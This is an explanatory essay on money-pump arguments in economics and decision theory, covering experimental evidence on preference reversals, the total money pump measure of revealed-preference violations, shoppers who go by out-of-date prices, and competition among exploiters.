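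Glenn Harrison made this kind of calculation for an earlier experiment in 1994 and put the average loss from inconsistency at 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if the decision was certain to count. He argued that participants had little reason to think harder. Braga objects that nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone. Harrison seems to have assumed that the overpriced bet was worth as much as the price the person put on the other bet. If it was worth less, the loss was larger. For example, if the woman prices the two bets at $3 and $5 but the second is worth only $1 to her, her expected loss is four times what Harrison's method would give.

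Some of the inconsistency may also be random error. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined existing data and found that incentives to answer truthfully make the prices people state more consistent with their choices. With such incentives, a model of stable preferences with random mistakes fits the data as well as any model could. A pump can take money from someone who makes random mistakes, but her losses don't show that she has stable cyclic preferences.

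People may also take more care over something they actually want. Peter Bohm had 26 Swedish students choose between two old cars, a dull but reliable Volvo and an Opel with red plush upholstery, and then bid for both. None bid more for the car they had turned down. Braga doubts that we can learn much about bets from this, because the students had five days to think about a single pair and could easily see that their bids should match their choice.

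People don't necessarily learn to be consistent in ordinary markets either. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets without a money pump, the gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not fade. One reason may be that only some mistakes lose money in a market. Suppose a man bids $8 for a mug that is worth $5 to him, and the market price turns out to be $4. He pays $4 and is happy with the purchase, so he has no reason to notice that he bid too much.

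Loomes and colleagues think that people rarely meet an obvious money pump outside the laboratory, except in confidence tricks. They suspect that people avoid those by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, more than by having consistent preferences. This matters for predicting how much inconsistent people will lose. It doesn't affect Gustafsson's argument, because he makes no such prediction. He also agrees with Frederic Schick that the size of the loss is irrelevant.

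### A money pump in a shopping record

Economists can also look for money pumps in what people buy. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives an example with two goods, say apples and bread. In the first week an apple costs $1 and a loaf costs $2, and a shopper buys one apple and two loaves. In the second week an apple costs $2 and a loaf costs $1, and she buys two apples and one loaf.

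| Week | What she buys | What she pays | What the other week's bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | $5 | $4 |

Each week she buys more of whichever good is dearer. An arbitrageur, someone who profits from price differences, can sell her what she wants each week for $5 and buy the other bundle in the market for $4. After two weeks he has made $2, and his stock of apples and bread is back where it began. (He needs to start with one apple and two loaves.)

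Lanier and colleagues apply this to any number of purchases. The arbitrageur sells the shopper everything she bought, in the order she bought it, but buys the same bundles in whatever order is cheapest. They call his maximum profit the total money pump.

This differs from the dean's pump because the arbitrageur doesn't make the shopper poorer. She pays $10 over the two weeks whether she buys from him or from a shop. The $2 is what she could have saved by buying the same bundles in the opposite order.

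### Money extracted, money overspent and utility wasted

Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump equals two other measures of how far the shopper falls short of perfect choice. Each measure uses the utility function that makes this shortfall smallest.

The first measure is how much she overspent. Suppose she wants the highest total utility over the whole period and can move money freely between weeks. Her overspending is the difference between what she paid and the least she could have paid for the same total utility.

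The second is how much utility she wasted. Here they suppose that each week she wants the highest value of U(x) − p·x, where U(x) is what bundle x is worth to her in dollars and p·x is what it costs. Her waste is the highest value she could have reached minus the value she did reach, added up over the weeks.

If the shopper thinks the two bundles are equally good, and no others would suit her better, she could have had the same utility for $8, so she overspent by $2. Measured in utility, she wasted $1 each week by not buying the cheaper bundle. If the first week's bundle is worth $1 more to her than the second week's, she wasted nothing in the first week and $2 in the second. If it is worth $3 more, she wasted $4 in the second week. Her total waste is at least $2 under any utility function, and $2 is the amount the arbitrageur can take.

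The proof has two parts.

1. When the arbitrageur reorders her purchases, the bundles stay the same, so their total utility does too. The only change is the money saved. She could have saved that money whatever her utility function is, so her waste can't be less than what he extracts.
2. Once he has found the cheapest order, nobody can make money by reordering the purchases again. Purchases with this property always fit some utility function that rises smoothly with more of any good and never rises faster as she gets more. Under that function, her waste is exactly what he extracts.

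The equality holds for any finite list of purchases at positive prices. But it is based on the utility function most favourable to the shopper, so the shopper may have wasted more than the total money pump.

### What the record can't reveal

A shopper can have a total money pump above zero even though his preferences never form a cycle. For example, he might buy one coffee when it costs $1 and two when it costs $2, because he has been paid in the meantime. An arbitrageur could buy two coffees at $1 and one at $2, spending $4, and sell him the three coffees for the $5 he paid. He always prefers more coffee to less and spends all the money he has for it. His total money pump is above zero only because the measure assumes that he could have moved money from one day to the other.

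An earlier measure would not count this against him. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced a money pump index. As Lanier and colleagues describe it, the index considers only purchases that break a weaker condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Under the axiom, someone who buys one bundle when she could have afforded another finds the first at least as good, and strictly prefers it if the other was cheaper. The axiom rules out any cycle of these preferences that contains a strict one. The man couldn't afford two coffees on the first day, so his purchases contain no such cycle. The purchases of apples and bread do, because each week the shopper passed up the other bundle when it was cheaper.

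The index is the average amount that an exploiter could extract from these cycles. Smeulders and colleagues proposed a measure in 2013 that uses the largest amount instead. Suppose someone's purchases contain two profitable cycles, worth $2 and $4, that both break the axiom and share no purchases. The average is $3, the largest is $4, and the total money pump is $6. If there are many small cycles, the average can be low even when the total is large.

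Even the stricter test can't establish that the shopper has cyclic preferences. She might have wanted bread in the first week, when she had guests who liked toast, and apples in the second. To apply the test, we have to assume that she wanted the same things in both weeks, whereas in the money-pump argument we stipulate it. She may also have consistent, unchanging preferences but be mistaken about the prices.

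### The shopper who uses old prices

Lanier and colleagues describe a consumer whose only problem is that her price information is out of date. She knows exactly what each bundle is worth to her and picks the best one for those old prices.

The shopper who buys apples and bread could be doing this. Suppose the two prices swap every week and she always relies on last week's prices. When apples cost $1 and bread costs $2, she thinks apples are more expensive, so she buys one apple and two loaves for $5. The next week she makes the opposite mistake and buys two apples and one loaf, again for $5. Someone who ignored prices and bought each bundle half the time would pay $4.50 a week on average.

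In most markets, last week's prices are a better guide than this. Lanier and colleagues work out the waste when each new price is a mixture of the previous price and a long-run average, plus a random change. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the previous price, and suppose the consumer is k periods behind. Her average waste per period is then

(1 − α^k) × S,

where S is how much more she would pay, on average, if she ignored prices than if she bought the same mix of bundles as cheaply as possible. The table shows her waste as a share of S.

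| Weight on the previous price | One period behind | Three periods behind | Seven periods behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 27% | 52% |

If prices change slowly, a consumer whose price information is well out of date can still do much better than one who ignores prices. A related formula covers a consumer who sometimes forgets to check prices. If she fails to update them half the time and the weight is 0.9, she wastes only about 9 per cent of S.

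For a consumer like this, the total money pump gives more than a lower bound, because the average money pump approaches her true waste as the record gets longer. This happens because the prices she has in mind follow the same long-run pattern as the real ones, so her true utility function is among those that minimize her waste. Under some further conditions, an economist can also use the record to work out how much more she values one bundle than another. But this depends on the explanation being right. If she had cyclic preferences, she would have no utility function, but the calculation would still produce one.

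### An arbitrageur who can't see the future

The arbitrageur who takes the total money pump has to know every price and purchase in advance. Lanier and colleagues prove that in the long run he can do just as well knowing only how often each price occurs and how often the consumer buys each bundle.

For example, suppose the two sets of prices for apples and bread are equally likely each week, whatever happened before. The shopper again goes by last week's prices, so her purchases are unrelated to this week's prices. Each week, the arbitrageur buys the cheaper bundle for $4. He sells her the bundle she wants for $4 or $5, or $4.50 on average, so he makes an average of 50 cents a week. An arbitrageur who could foresee everything might do better over a few weeks, but the difference in average profit shrinks to zero as the weeks go by.

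The result requires the pattern of prices and purchases to stay the same over time and events far apart in time to be almost independent. The arbitrageur also needs enough stock to cover a run of weeks in which the chooser keeps wanting the same bundle, which is difficult with goods that spoil quickly, such as apples and bread.

The long-run result partly meets Gustafsson's condition on what the exploiter may know, because the arbitrageur can profit without knowing what will happen next. But he knows today's prices, while the shopper has only old information. Her losses therefore resemble those of the man who sold his sealed envelope more than those of an agent that pays to avoid its own later choices.

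### Competition among exploiters

Other traders might notice how much the arbitrageur is making and start to compete. If one of them offers the shopper her bundle for $4.90, another can offer it for $4.80, and so on until the price is close to $4. She then pays about $8 instead of $10 for the same bundles in the same order, although she is as badly informed as before.

For this to happen, other traders must be free to enter the market, know what she will buy, and have somewhere to store the goods. She must also be able to compare their offers. If she can't keep track of prices, she may not notice that one trader is cheaper than another.

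Competition gives less protection to an agent with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson discusses Etchart's suggestion that competition among exploiters would lower their prices. He replies that each exploiter would make less profit, but their victims would still lose their money. Suppose several deans compete to sell the professor his contracts, and the fee falls from $20 to the one cent that each swap costs in paperwork. Going once around the cycle now costs him three cents instead of $60. But his preferences give him no reason to stop, and after 2,000 rounds he has still lost $60. Competition helped the shopper more because the arbitrageur's profit came from a saving that traders could pass on, and swapping contracts in a circle produces no such saving.

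Competition can help an agent more if it looks ahead. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays for A− because this ends the offers. Now suppose that a second exploiter will offer it B and then C even if it pays the first. If it pays, it will hold A− when those offers arrive. It would accept C if it refused B, so it takes B to avoid ending up with C. If it doesn't pay, it also ends up with B, as before, so it has no reason to pay.

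The professor can't count on either kind of protection, because only his own dean can sell him a post at the university.
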